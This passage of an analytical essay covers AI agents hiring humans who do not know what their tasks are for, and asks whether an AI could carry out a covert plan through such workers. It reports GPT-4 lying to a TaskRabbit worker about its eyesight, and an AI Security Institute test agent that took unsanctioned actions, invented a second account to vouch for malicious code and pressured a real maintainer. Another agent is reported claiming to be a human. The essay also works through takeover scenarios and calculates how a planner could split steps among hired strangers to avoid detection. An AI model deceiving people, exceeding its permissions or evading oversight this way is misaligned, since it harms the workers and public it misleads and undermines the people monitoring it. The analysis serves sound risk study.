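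A requester's good rating could mislead workers. In 2022 a requester called AI Insights had a 99 per cent approval rating when it posted its tasks, so workers felt safe doing them, according to Turkopticon's *Open Letter to Amazon Mturk*. It then rejected the whole batch, more than 75,000 tasks by the letter's count and 70,000 by Irani's. Amazon's representatives later admitted that the rejections were unfair and resulted from a coding error, but the company would not pay the workers or repair their ratings. The full title of Kauffman's *On the AI insights Issue* quotes Amazon's reply that it was "not able to make any retroactive changes".

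By then workers were running Turkopticon themselves. Their committee had surveyed members, chosen mass rejections as the grievance most of them shared, and petitioned Amazon to limit how many rejections could count against a worker when a requester rejected everything. The petition gathered a few thousand signatures. Amazon met the organisers over three years but conceded nothing. Turkopticon had more success helping people recover mistakenly suspended accounts, and it sent Amazon a weekly list of bad requesters, according to its *Breaking News*. In 2024 it extended its work to data workers on all platforms. Some people were still working on Mechanical Turk almost full-time when Amazon announced its closure, a Turkopticon organiser says in TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk*. The closure left Turkopticon's years of reviews with little practical use.

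None of these campaigns asked requesters to reveal what the work was for. The Data Labelers Association, which workers founded in Kenya in 2025, has made that demand, along with complaints about insecure contracts and mental health. Its president, Joan Kinyua, told the reporters who investigated Appen that companies should disclose "who are we working for, what is the purpose of this". She said in the Pulitzer Center account that some workers learn only afterwards that a project endangered other people, and then keep blaming themselves. Companies can ignore her request unless a law gives workers a right to this information.

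### What an effective refusal needs

The cases suggest that a refusal works best when workers learn the purpose in time to act, refuse as a group, control a step that is hard to replace, and have some protection. The cases are a biased sample, because refusals that fail quietly leave little record.

| Case | When they knew | Numbers | Hard to replace? | Protection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
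| Google's air gap, 2018 | Before building it | Nine | Yes | Standing in the firm | Postponed or reduced |
| Google's Maven petition, 2018 | During the contract | Over 3,000 | Partly | Standing in the firm | Google left; Maven continued |
| Google's classified deal, 2026 | Before signing | Over 600 | No | Standing in the firm | Google signed |
| Polaroid, 1970 | After sales had begun | Two, then a small group | No | None | Official ban in 1971, withdrawal in 1977 |
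| East Kilbride, 1974 | Before the overhaul | A unionised factory | Yes | Union | Engines idle for four years |
| Fos, 2025 | Before loading | A unionised port | Yes, at that port | Union | One consignment stopped |
| GeoHIVE | After a few sets | One, then a few | No | Could leave freely | None known |

Workers must learn the purpose of their work before they hand it over if they want to keep it from being used. The press revealed the Maven labellers' role only long after Google had their labels. A late discovery is still useful if the work continues, as it did at Polaroid. Toloka's workers could have stopped supplying NTechLab in 2023 if they had recognised its name, although the company would have kept the work it had already received.

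How many workers refuse matters less than what position they hold. Nine engineers achieved more than 600 signatories did. On a microtask platform, even a very large boycott could fail. A batch of 70,000 tasks at thirty seconds each takes about 583 hours of work. Researchers estimated that Mechanical Turk had about 50,000 active workers. If 99 per cent of them refused the batch, the remaining 500 could finish it in about seventy minutes.

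Some data workers are much harder to replace than that. Appen had few other places to find Somali speakers, so Ismail and his fellow transcribers in Kenya were probably better able to hold up a project than thousands of people drawing boxes. They could not use that advantage because nobody had told them what the recordings were for.

Protection matters most to people who want to keep their jobs. Fulton's union protected him. Hunter lost her job, but the campaign she helped start continued. Polaroid finally withdrew after a former employee, who had no job there to lose, gave evidence to a newspaper. A single worker with a document can achieve something that a mass refusal cannot, if the client cares about its reputation. Polaroid cared because it sold cameras to the public, whereas NTechLab's main customers in Moscow already knew what its software was for.

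## Have AI systems already given tasks to people who did not know the purpose?

Mechanical Turk workers who disliked a job could try to find out who was behind it. If an AI agent posts the job, the only person to find may be someone who set a broad goal and never saw the posting. The evidence for the published cases varies in strength. Some are shown, meaning that the people who ran the system released records of what it did. Others are probable, because the evidence points more to software acting by itself than to a person at a keyboard. Others are only claimed, sometimes by a company promoting a product.

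### The worker who asked about robots

The best-known case comes from tests of OpenAI's GPT-4, which became public in March 2023. Testers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, wanted to see whether the model could get people online to help it. OpenAI published an excerpt, which drew more attention than the testers had expected. They later released a fuller log, *The TaskRabbit example*, which shows how much of the work they did themselves.

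The testers instructed the model to hire a human to open an account for it at 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep programs out. They gave it an account on TaskRabbit, an odd-job site, along with the false name Mary Brown and a debit card with $250 on it. The model had no browser, so a researcher typed and clicked as it directed, and was fairly forgiving when its commands were unclear.

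The model wrote the job description, offered $20 and chose a worker, who opened the account about 15 minutes after their first messages. Logging in then required another CAPTCHA, which the model planned to pass to a second copy of itself. A researcher replaced that step with a note that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The model then sent the worker a screenshot, and he solved the CAPTCHA.

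Another puzzle then appeared, and the worker asked, with a laughing emoji, whether he was dealing with a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told him that it had a vision impairment. He sent the answer, but the puzzle expired before the model submitted it, and the researcher ended the test to avoid bothering him further.

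The test shows that GPT-4 deceived a worker about what it was, since nobody wrote the excuse for it. It does not show that GPT-4 would have hired anyone on its own initiative, because the testers set the task, paid for it and suggested going back to the worker. In *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, the blogger thinkingaides emphasizes the instructions and the card, and doubts that many people who heard the story read the log. That is a fair complaint about the popular version, but it doesn't explain away the lie about eyesight. The log omits the exact wording of the opening prompt, so outsiders cannot check whether anything in it besides the false name encouraged secrecy.

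The worker had noticed the best clue available to him, since a client who needs CAPTCHAs solved is unusually likely to be a program, but the excuse gave him another explanation for the request. He understood the task and was wrong only about who wanted it done. A researcher had to operate the browser for the model in that episode, but agents can now do this themselves.

### RentAHuman

In February 2026 Alexander Liteplo, a cryptocurrency engineer, launched RentAHuman to let AI agents hire people for physical tasks. Soon after, the site claimed more than 81,000 workers and around 80 active agents, according to The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks*. Financial Express' *Beyond the bot* later reported more than 160,000 people and 81 agents, or roughly 2,000 people for each agent. One early posting offered $100 to anyone who would stand in a crowded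 place with a sign saying that an AI had paid them to hold it. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* said the site was probably just a gimmick.

Mehta and Deshkumar took the first careful measurements. On 20 February they downloaded all 303 publicly visible postings and sorted them by how they had reached the site. Of these, 204 came through the ordinary web page, 52 through a programming interface, and 47 through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI systems to outside tools. About a third of the postings, 99 in all, therefore came through channels built for software.

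Workers could not have learned this from the label that described the requester, which read "human" on all but three postings. One of those three seems to have come from a programming account labelled "other", so perhaps not quite all of the 99 were labelled "human", but the label was useless either way. Two thirds of the jobs came through the web page, so a worker who assumed from the site's slogan, "Robots need your body", that every requester was an AI would probably have been wrong.

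The 99 postings don't prove there were 99 AI requesters. A person can write a short program that posts a batch of jobs, or dictate a job to an AI assistant and let it fill in the form. An agent with a broad goal can also decide by itself to hire somebody. All three kinds of posting reach the site by the same route, but only the last would be part of an AI-directed plan. Some agents may also have used the web page, so Mehta and Deshkumar treat 99 as a minimum for automated postings. The number of jobs that an AI system thought of could be higher or lower than 99. Banyan Hill's *Is RentAHuman the Future of Labor?*, an investors' newsletter, overlooks this when it concludes from the study that AI agents seem to start around a third of the jobs.

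The timing suggests that software was at least doing the posting. The median gap between postings was about four minutes in the software channels and about 34 minutes on the web page. The busiest software account, the one with three names, posted twenty jobs, typically 28 seconds apart. Another account, Cursor Agent, posted seven design and programming jobs, apparently from inside a code editor. Mehta and Deshkumar think that an assistant in the editor could hire people without the developer noticing. That is possible, but the developer might equally have asked it to hire them.

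### A cold drink and a library's opening hours

An account called Clawdia, connected through the protocol, posted a job asking someone to bring a cold soft drink to a man at the door of a named venue in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 that day. Mehta and Deshkumar present this as an AI agent ordering a physical delivery with no apparent human review. But the posting reads like a joke between friends, and a person may well have dictated it, since somebody had to know where the man would be. Anyone who took the job would have known the place, the time and the drink, but not the reason. Mehta and Deshkumar show the posting but only claim that an AI system thought of it, and they do not report that anyone delivered the drink.

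There is better evidence of automation in at least seven postings from a system called GroundAssist. The job was to telephone a public library, confirm its opening hours, and send the number dialled, the time of the call and the hours to a web address where a program would collect them. At least one posting gave an address that works only on the computer where it is typed, so a worker's answer would never have reached the program. Anyone who read that posting before it went out would probably have noticed, so software probably issued these jobs without anybody checking each one.

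The purpose of the calls is unknown. Mehta and Deshkumar classify them as reconnaissance, because a system that can check a library's hours can also check whether someone is at work. But a developer testing a fact-checking service might also start with a library. The caller would have heard the same opening hours either way, so she could not tell from the task which explanation was right.

Few workers seem to have got as far as a completed job. The study's counts of what had become of each posting do add up:

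| Status on 20 February 2026 | Postings |
|---|---|
| Open | 168 |
| Cancelled | 50 |
| Assigned to a worker | 39 |
| Completed | 37 |
| Partly filled | 9 |

Of the 37 completed postings, 35 had no worker on record. By these counts, requesters had hired someone for about 50 jobs, or one in six. Other totals in the study are inconsistent and not safe to use. The number of applications in the text differs from the number in a table, and the figures for the share of places that requesters filled contradict one another. The six categories of abuse add up to 35 postings, but the total in the test of screening rules is 51.

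Few people were hired, but others may have done tasks without being hired. One of the two researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof. The requester got the follow but never accepted the application or paid. The same thing could explain the 35 completed jobs that had no worker, but so could requesters losing interest and closing the posting, and a single trial cannot show how often it happens. According to Banyan Hill, a *WIRED* reporter applied for several jobs and earned nothing. Many of the jobs on offer were marketing stunts.

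Apart from YeckehZaare's count of listings, most later information about RentAHuman comes from its own advertising. By late 2026 the site claimed more than 787,000 profiles. A profile is an offer to work, so the figure does not show how many people have been hired, whether by humans or by AI agents. The home page now also advertises sign-holding campaigns, comparisons of designs and data collection "on autopilot", and suggests sending someone to inspect a shopfront or collect a package. These services would be as useful to human customers as to agents.

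### The shop with an AI manager

Employees of an AI-run shop have a better idea of who is giving the orders. In April 2026 Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, opened Andon Market and put an AI agent called Luna in charge. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a credit card. They say they want to measure what such agents can and cannot do. Barmann sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market the start-up (*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, 2026).

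Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone, offered work to about half of them and hired two. The Indian Express' *AI hiring humans* reports that some applicants did not know they were talking to an AI. This is probable but not proven, because the account of the hiring comes largely from Andon Labs. The company had some reason to exaggerate how well Luna did on the phone, but less reason to admit that it had not told people they were talking to an AI.

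Those applicants knew they were applying to work in a shop. Like the TaskRabbit worker, they did not know that the requester was an AI, and a person might reasonably turn down a job for that reason alone. A worker who asks may not get a reliable answer. An earlier Andon Labs agent, which ran a vending machine in Anthropic's office, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, Observer reports.

By August the shop had three employees, all of whom knew about Luna. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which summarises a report in *The New York Times*, quotes employee Kaia Rivera saying she has to "boss the boss" because Luna forgets things. Luna had approved every request for time off, even when that left nobody to open the shop, and was down $62,000. Researchers at Andon Labs review its messages to the staff. This shows that an AI system can direct people's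 daily work, at least while humans monitor it and pay for its mistakes.

Luna recommended firing an employee, but people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, according to Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*. The headlines therefore overstate Luna's role. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written, and recommended dismissal once reminded.

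Andon Labs wanted publicity for its AI manager. A business that kept its AI manager secret would stay out of the news, so published cases don't indicate how many people work for an AI system without knowing it.

### A bug fix that a second user vouched for

The clearest recent case involves a request for approval, not hiring. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests what advanced models can do, ran a hacking exercise on simulated networks 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

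According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of those runs. Seventeen of the actions came from nine of the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) explains that one of these agents mistakenly concluded that it could reach its target through a real open-source program. Anyone may propose a change to such a program, and its maintainer, often a volunteer, decides whether to accept it. The agent proposed a change with malicious code hidden inside. For the plan to work, the maintainer only had to do a routine task and approve what looked like a repair.

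Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas, saw what looked like a discussion among strangers, but the agent had created both accounts that disagreed with him. When he posted a warning that the change was a trap, the account that had proposed it insisted that it was harmless, and the second account joined in to agree. WorkOS's *An agent invented a reviewer to get its pull request merged* (2026) reproduces AISI's anonymised version of the second account's comment, in which a user says that the bug affects them every day, that they have read the code and found nothing wrong, and that they would like to see the change accepted.

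Demir began to doubt his conclusion after two people disagreed with him. He ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help him assess it, and found that he had been right. The maintainer confirmed that the code was malicious and closed the request on security grounds. AISI's summary credits the maintainer, but according to the Reuters account that SC Media follows, the student's warning came first.

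The refusal was possible because the code itself was harmful. Anyone able to read it could find the harm, whatever story came with it and however many users had vouched for it. Inspecting the task would not have helped the person phoning the library, whose part would have been harmless under any plan. Checking the requester would have been harder. Demir told Reuters, in NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, "I actually thought it was a human because it was clearly lying to me." He learned that it was an AI agent only when AISI contacted him. AISI had found the activity through its own monitoring, after an alert about unusual data leaving its systems.

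An AI agent invented people and used them to pressure a real person to commit a harmful act. He refused. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but AISI had not forbidden it either, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. AISI cannot yet say how far the agent understood that real people were involved, or how likely such behaviour is outside tests. According to *Comment un étudiant texan a dénoncé une tentative de piratage*, by Marchandon, Satter and O'Hare, Anthropic said the conditions were deliberately permissive and did not represent any of its production models.

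AISI has found no resulting harm, though it writes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were vigilant. Demir had come across the project because he wanted to improve his CV after more than twenty employers turned him down for internships that summer.

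## Could an AI carry out a plan through people who each see one piece?

An AI-directed plan is a series of steps toward a goal in which an AI system decides who does what. In the published cases, AI systems asked people for little more than single errands or approvals, though one managed a shop under human supervision. The argument that an AI could carry out a much longer plan through people who do not understand it predates these cases. It began as a reply to the idea that software without a body cannot do much harm.

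### One person who can be fooled

Yudkowsky (2008), a researcher who had spent years on the dangers of advanced AI, disputed the comforting idea that a machine might think very fast but would still have to wait for human hands. In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he asked readers to imagine humanity locked in a box, able to touch the outside world only through mechanical arms that move a few thousandths of a millimetre per second. People in the box would put all their ingenuity into getting faster arms as soon as possible. Human helpers would be the slow arms for a machine that thinks a million times faster than we do, and it would need them only until it had something better.

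In Yudkowsky's example, the machine places some orders with commercial suppliers over the internet. Then it finds one person online who can be "paid, blackmailed, or fooled by the right background story" into accepting a delivery and doing one physical step. He guessed that the whole sequence might take about a week.

The human part of this plan is small and quite believable, since the suppliers fill orders and the helper follows instructions. Human criminals have already got people to do similar things by all three methods. Russian recruiters paid Yaroslav Suzanskyi and, according to Ukraine's security service, blackmailed a 14-year-old girl, while scammers fooled Lo-Letha Hall. The rest of the example is much harder to judge because it depends on the machine making scientific advances that nobody had made and building equipment that nobody has built.

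Yudkowsky presented his example as one imaginable path, not a forecast, and wrote that a machine blocked on one path would choose another. He warned that each added detail makes a story less probable, though people often find the detailed version more convincing. He also warned against inferring what a machine would be motivated to do from what it could do, so his example is about ability and leaves open whether any AI would have such a goal.

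Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the case again in 2025, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In its online supplement, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, they write that an AI could get help by paying people, blackmailing them, tricking them or just asking. They compare such an AI to crime bosses who have run their businesses from prison. They think an extremely capable AI might need only a couple of assistants with access to a laboratory. In *Wouldn’t AI only care about the digital realm?* they argue that an AI would care about the physical world because computers need physical infrastructure and most goals are easier to reach with material resources, which is why people dig mines without wanting to live underground.

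Yudkowsky and Soares's evidence that people will help an AI is more mixed. When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o, many users demanded it back, though it had only flattered them. This shows that people can become attached to a program, and some might well do it a favour if it asked. They also mention a language model that brought hundreds of people to a nonexistent Halloween parade. Nobody was directing that crowd, so the example is evidence only that people act on false information, which was already well accepted.

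In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky supposes that AI systems have only roughly human skills but are extremely numerous. Using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that the computers used to train the first such system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. These copies could recruit people by deception, threats or sincere promises, and some recruits need not know whom they are helping. Karnofsky simply assumes that the copies would cooperate against humanity, because he wants to know what would happen if they did.

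Yudkowsky's machine needs only one or two helpers because it is so intelligent. A less intelligent one would have to rely on ordinary methods, which take more steps and more people, and a plan like that is easier to compare with the evidence.

### What such a plan needs

To carry out such a plan, an AI would first have to keep track of a long piece of work. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. Its estimate for GPT-4, the model in the TaskRabbit test, was about three and a half minutes. In May 2026, its estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours.

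A plan that would take one person three months, or about 500 hours, is five doublings beyond sixteen hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* found in January 2026 that the length of task models can complete had been doubling every 89 days since 2024, and in June Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months. If either rate held, models would reach 500 hours in roughly fifteen to twenty months.

That is a long extrapolation from a limited measurement. METR says that its present tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The tasks are mostly software work, where a program can check the result, and they don't depend on people who might turn up late or misunderstand instructions. A 50% success rate is also a low standard for a plan that has to work the first time.

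The second requirement is cover stories that people believe. The best evidence is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human without being told which, and rated it again. The chats lasted a median of 14 minutes. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. The debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. After they trained for eight more hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them, the AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

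The AI's advantage came from volume. It typically wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than coached debaters.

In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave 21 pence more than a comparison group that had chatted about something else, while those who had talked to a professional fundraiser gave 7 pence more than that group.

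In research on persuasion, the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Changing someone's opinion is different from getting them to run an errand under false pretences, but this second result applies directly to cover stories. If people cannot spot false statements about public policy, which they can look up, they are unlikely to spot one about why a client wants a photograph.

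The participants were paid volunteers with at most a pound at stake, and they had no reason to think anyone could be hurt if they believed their partner. The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and about four and a half months after the charity experiment there was no detectable effect on new donations. Fading would not stop someone from doing an errand that takes an hour, but the person might reconsider afterwards and report it.

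A planner may not need to be persuasive, since about a third of the workers in Lasecki and colleagues' study copied out the realistic credit card without any persuasion.

The third requirement is money and accounts to spend it from. In the cases where outsiders can see how an AI system got its money, people provided it. The GPT-4 testers supplied a debit card, and Andon Labs gave Luna, the AI manager of its shop, its starting money. Luna ran the shop at a loss, so it is not evidence that an AI can cover its own costs. A related obstacle, according to Hackenburg and colleagues, is that even a very persuasive AI can reach people only on platforms that let it in. They expect identity checks to tighten as AI improves.

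Fourth, the planner has to know whether each step worked. That was easy with bounding boxes, because a second worker could look at the same photograph. A photograph can show that a parcel is on a doorstep, but not that it contains the right part. A human organiser can send someone who understands the job to check. A planner whose helpers each know only their own piece has nobody to send, unless it tells one of them more.

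Finally, the AI has to recover when a step fails. The AI agent that invented a second user to vouch for its malicious code recovered quickly, whereas Luna forgot its own rules and its staff had to work around it. The agent faced a single objection while Luna ran a shop for months, which may explain some of the difference. Carrying out a plan through dozens of hired strangers would be more like running the shop.

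### Fifty steps

In a hypothetical plan, 50 people each do one step and get it right 90 per cent of the time, and one bad step ruins everything. The chance that all 50 steps go right is 0.9 to the power of 50, which is 0.5 per cent, or about one in 200. This calculation illustrates Yudkowsky's warning about added detail.

The planner could hire two people for each step and need only one of them to get it right. Both would fail together one time in a hundred, so each step would work 99 per cent of the time and the whole plan about 60 per cent of the time.

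But everyone the AI hires is also a possible witness. If each person independently has a 2 per cent chance of noticing that something is wrong, the chance that at least one of 50 people notices is 64 per cent. With 100 people it is 87 per cent.

Noticing the plan does not stop it unless the person reports it and someone acts on the report. The last two columns of the table give the chance that the plan is completed, first assuming that one in ten of those who notice gets it stopped, then assuming that all of them do.

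| Hires per step | People hired | All steps done (%) | Someone notices (%) | Completed, if 1 in 10 who notice stops it (%) | Completed, if all who notice stop it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.5 | 63.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 100 | 60.5 | 86.7 | 49.5 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 150 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 70.4 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 200 | 99.5 | 98.2 | 66.7 | 1.8 |

If only one in ten of the workers who notice the plan gets it stopped, the planner does best with three people per step and succeeds 70 per cent of the time. If everyone who notices gets it stopped, the planner succeeds at most 8 per cent of the time. The workers are equally observant in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what happens after they notice.

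The record so far is closer to the first case. Walter Somers's warnings did not stop its order for steel tubes, and Krystal Kauffman's refusal presumably left the work on the desert footpaths to others. Sinan Can Demir, the student who spotted the malicious code, got it stopped, but he argued in public, on a page the program's maintainer was bound to read.

The calculation leaves out several factors, some of which would raise the plan's chance of success and some of which would lower it. One is that two people with the same bad instructions will make the same mistake. One system on RentAHuman asked callers to send their results to an address that could never have received them, so hiring a second caller would not have helped. If about half of all failures came from faulty instructions, two hires per step would raise the plan's chance of success to only 7 per cent instead of 60.

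A planner that could check each result would hire a second person only when the first had failed. It would need about 56 people to finish all 50 steps, and the chance that somebody noticed would be 67 per cent, compared with 87 per cent if it hired in duplicate. Checking therefore helps the planner more than duplicate hiring does, but it is also the requirement with the least evidence.

The planner might also change the plan when a step fails, as Yudkowsky expected, whereas the calculation treats any failure as final. It might find a shorter plan too. A ten-step plan in which each step has a 90 per cent chance of success works 35 per cent of the time without duplicating any step, and Yudkowsky's example has only one hired helper.

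The 2 per cent is the least certain figure. It could be close to zero if every fragment looks ordinary, since a worker usually cannot tell a rare harmful task from the many innocent ones that resemble it. It could be much higher for people with some expertise, like those at the forge that made the tubes. Workers are also likely to notice the same things, so the chance that at least one of them notices is probably lower than the table shows.

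### Nobody who knows the plan

The workers in the historical cases also saw only pieces, but somebody always knew the whole. Abdul Qadeer Khan's network bought parts from firms that did not know the parts were for Libya's centrifuges, but Khan and his closest associates knew. So did the Tinner family, who ended up working for the CIA. A former employee with evidence exposed Polaroid's secret sales to the South African government. People in an inner circle quarrel, get frightened, want money or develop a conscience, and investigators know how to use all of these.

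Even a small inner circle is a risk. If five people know a plan and each has a 5 per cent chance of talking in any given year, the chance that at least one talks within three years is 54 per cent.

An AI might direct a plan that no human involved understands. Police could arrest everyone who took part and learn only that one had collected a parcel, another had rented a room and a third had made some telephone calls. Crime bosses in prison differ in this respect because their lieutenants know whom they work for, and some of them testify.

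An insider's evidence is also more useful than a worker's. A courier can tell the police that a job felt odd, and an officer may reasonably do nothing about it. An insider can tell them what the plan is, who is in it and what happens next. Without an insider, the authorities have to work out the plan from odd jobs reported in different places, which Britain's trade department failed to do when two firms were making parts for the same gun. So the lack of an insider mostly lowers the last figure in the calculation, the chance that a report leads to action.

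The need for funding has also forced some disclosure. The leaders of the Manhattan Project had to explain the bomb to seven members of Congress to get the money for it. An AI with its own money would not have to convince anyone to fund it.

The gap may not be so complete, for three reasons. First, an AI system leaves records that a human conspirator does not. The GPT-4 testers could read the model's reasoning about whether to admit that it was a robot, and the AI Security Institute discovered its agents' attacks on real people through its own monitoring. A developer who reads such records has something like an informant, though an imperfect one, because a model may not write down everything that influences it. This does not help if nobody is monitoring the system.

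Second, many AI agents work for someone. A person who gives an agent a broad goal and a credit card does not know the plan, but he sees the bills and can switch the agent off. He is a weaker safeguard than an insider, because he may be pleased with the results and never ask how the agent got them.

Third, Karnofsky's scenario needs AI systems to cooperate with one another. If a plan used many systems from different companies, one of them might refuse to help or tell its users about the plan, and so become the missing insider. Nobody knows how likely that is. Demir used Claude, an Anthropic model, to help him examine malicious code written by an agent running on another Anthropic model, so there is at least one example of a system helping to expose another.

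### Objections and replies

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, doubts that instructions are enough. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, discuss when AI systems could keep themselves going without people. Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the work depends on tacit knowledge, which skilled people have but have never written down. An AI directing unskilled helpers would have the same trouble, since it could not tell them what nobody had recorded.

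Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because automating skilled work is profitable, and that systems with enough general ability could learn an unfamiliar job by trial and error, though they would do it badly at first.

Trial and error is a better answer for a company than for a secret plan, because every failed attempt takes time, uses up materials and adds another person who might notice. Lee's objection is strong against plans that involve making something that is hard to produce, but weak against plans built from errands almost anyone can do. Most of the jobs in the published cases were errands of this kind.

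Cotra and Lee also discuss people who wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever an AI tells them. Lee accepts that this could become possible a decade or more before robots can replace human workers, but he thinks, and hopes, that people would not put up with it. He has in mind people who know that an AI is in charge of everything. Luna's employees knew their manager was an AI and took the job anyway, and someone who takes a single errand through an app has much less to put up with.

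Yudkowsky set out to answer the objection about physical delay in 2008, and people who expect very capable AI still raise it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes systems that work at 10 to 100 times human speed, but says the response time of the physical world may limit them. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he has no commercial reason to play down what AI can do. Lee gives the example of a firm whose delivery robots he once thought would soon be everywhere. Six years later, the firm has grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere.

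Yudkowsky argues that a fast-thinking AI would use its time to find a route with few slow steps. Such a route may not exist, and his own example relies on technology that does not exist yet. Without one, a plan can move only as fast as couriers and deliveries. Fifty steps that take two days each and must happen in order would last over three months, giving workers time to compare notes and investigators time to connect reports. An AI could shorten this by running steps in parallel through a platform, but only if they don't depend on each other.

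The planner has to pay everyone it hires, and a platform or a bank can see which account paid whom, for what and when. These payment records are the best substitute for an insider, because they connect pieces that the workers cannot connect. But somebody needs a reason to look at them, and fifty small payments to odd-job workers look like the accounts of a busy small business. If the planner uses several platforms, each has only some of the records. The scammers who sent Hall to collect a package had left a record with Uber, and nearly two years after her death nobody had caught them. So records are likely to be more useful for reconstructing a plan than for interrupting one, unless the platform is already looking for a pattern.

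Yudkowsky's example depends on suppliers filling the orders without asking much, but they may be suspicious, especially of a new customer who wants something unusual. In weapons procurement, Walter Somers asked questions and reported its doubts, whereas the Malaysian factory that made centrifuge parts apparently asked nobody. An AI could have an answer ready for any question, but it would need a person if a supplier asked for a reference, a site visit or a meeting with the managing director. That person would have to face questions about the whole order, and so would be harder to keep ignorant than a courier.

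Karnofsky considers whether people would see warning signs and stop an AI in time. He expects some warning signs but notes that in civil wars and revolutions, people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning together. His analogy fits a sudden revolt by AI systems that are already everywhere. A plan that requires hiring dozens of strangers gives more warning, though the warning would come as dozens of small, separate complaints about odd jobs.

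## Who is responsible when the person who did the act did not know?

If fifty strangers each carried out one step of a plan, a prosecutor would have to decide which of them had committed a crime. For most serious offences, that depends on what each person knew or intended. Courts settled long ago how to handle cases where a human planner used people who knew nothing, but cases where the planner is not a person are newer.

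### The innocent agent

In the 1570s an Englishman called Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) recounts that the court convicted Saunders of murdering the child and did not convict his wife. Lawyers call someone in her position, who unknowingly carries out another person's crime, an innocent agent. The case is an awkward example because Saunders had meant the apple for his wife, not the child, but the principle has lasted.

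Section 2.06 of the Model Penal Code, a template that American states adapt for their own laws, contains a version of this rule. A person is guilty if he has the state of mind the offence requires and causes "an innocent or irresponsible person" to do the act. The Hawaii State Legislature enacted nearly the same words in 1972. Colorado's version, in Justia's *§ 18-1-602. Behavior of another* (2016), specifies that someone can be innocent because she was unaware that the act was criminal. So if Lo-Letha Hall had collected William Brock's money, an American court could have treated the scammers who sent her as having taken it themselves.

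The rule excuses a worker only for what she did not know. The boy near Kyiv thought he was working for Ukraine's security service, but he knew he was burning lorries.

In a finely divided plan, many workers will not have committed an offence, so they will not need an excuse. Krook imagines an AI agent that hires one person to rent storage space and another to buy tickets to a sporting event. Both errands are legal, so a prosecutor could charge these people only as accomplices and would have to prove that they knew what they were helping with. An English court held in 1950 that an accomplice must at least know the essential facts that make up the offence.

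### Wilful blindness

A worker might try to stay innocent by avoiding information about her work. The US Supreme Court limited this defense in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case about a deep fryer. A Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech bought one of SEB's fryers and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then asked a lawyer whether it was free to sell its fryer without telling him it was a copy, according to Foley & Lardner's *Supreme Court Says Willful Blindness Can Satisfy Knowledge Requirement For Induced Infringment*. The Court held that this amounted to knowing about the patent.

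According to the court's summary on FindLaw, a defendant is wilfully blind if she believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately acts to avoid learning of it. Someone who is reckless, and ignores a risk she knows about, does not meet this standard. Nor does someone who is negligent, and never thinks of a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Justice Kennedy dissented because he thought that wilful blindness was not the same as knowledge.

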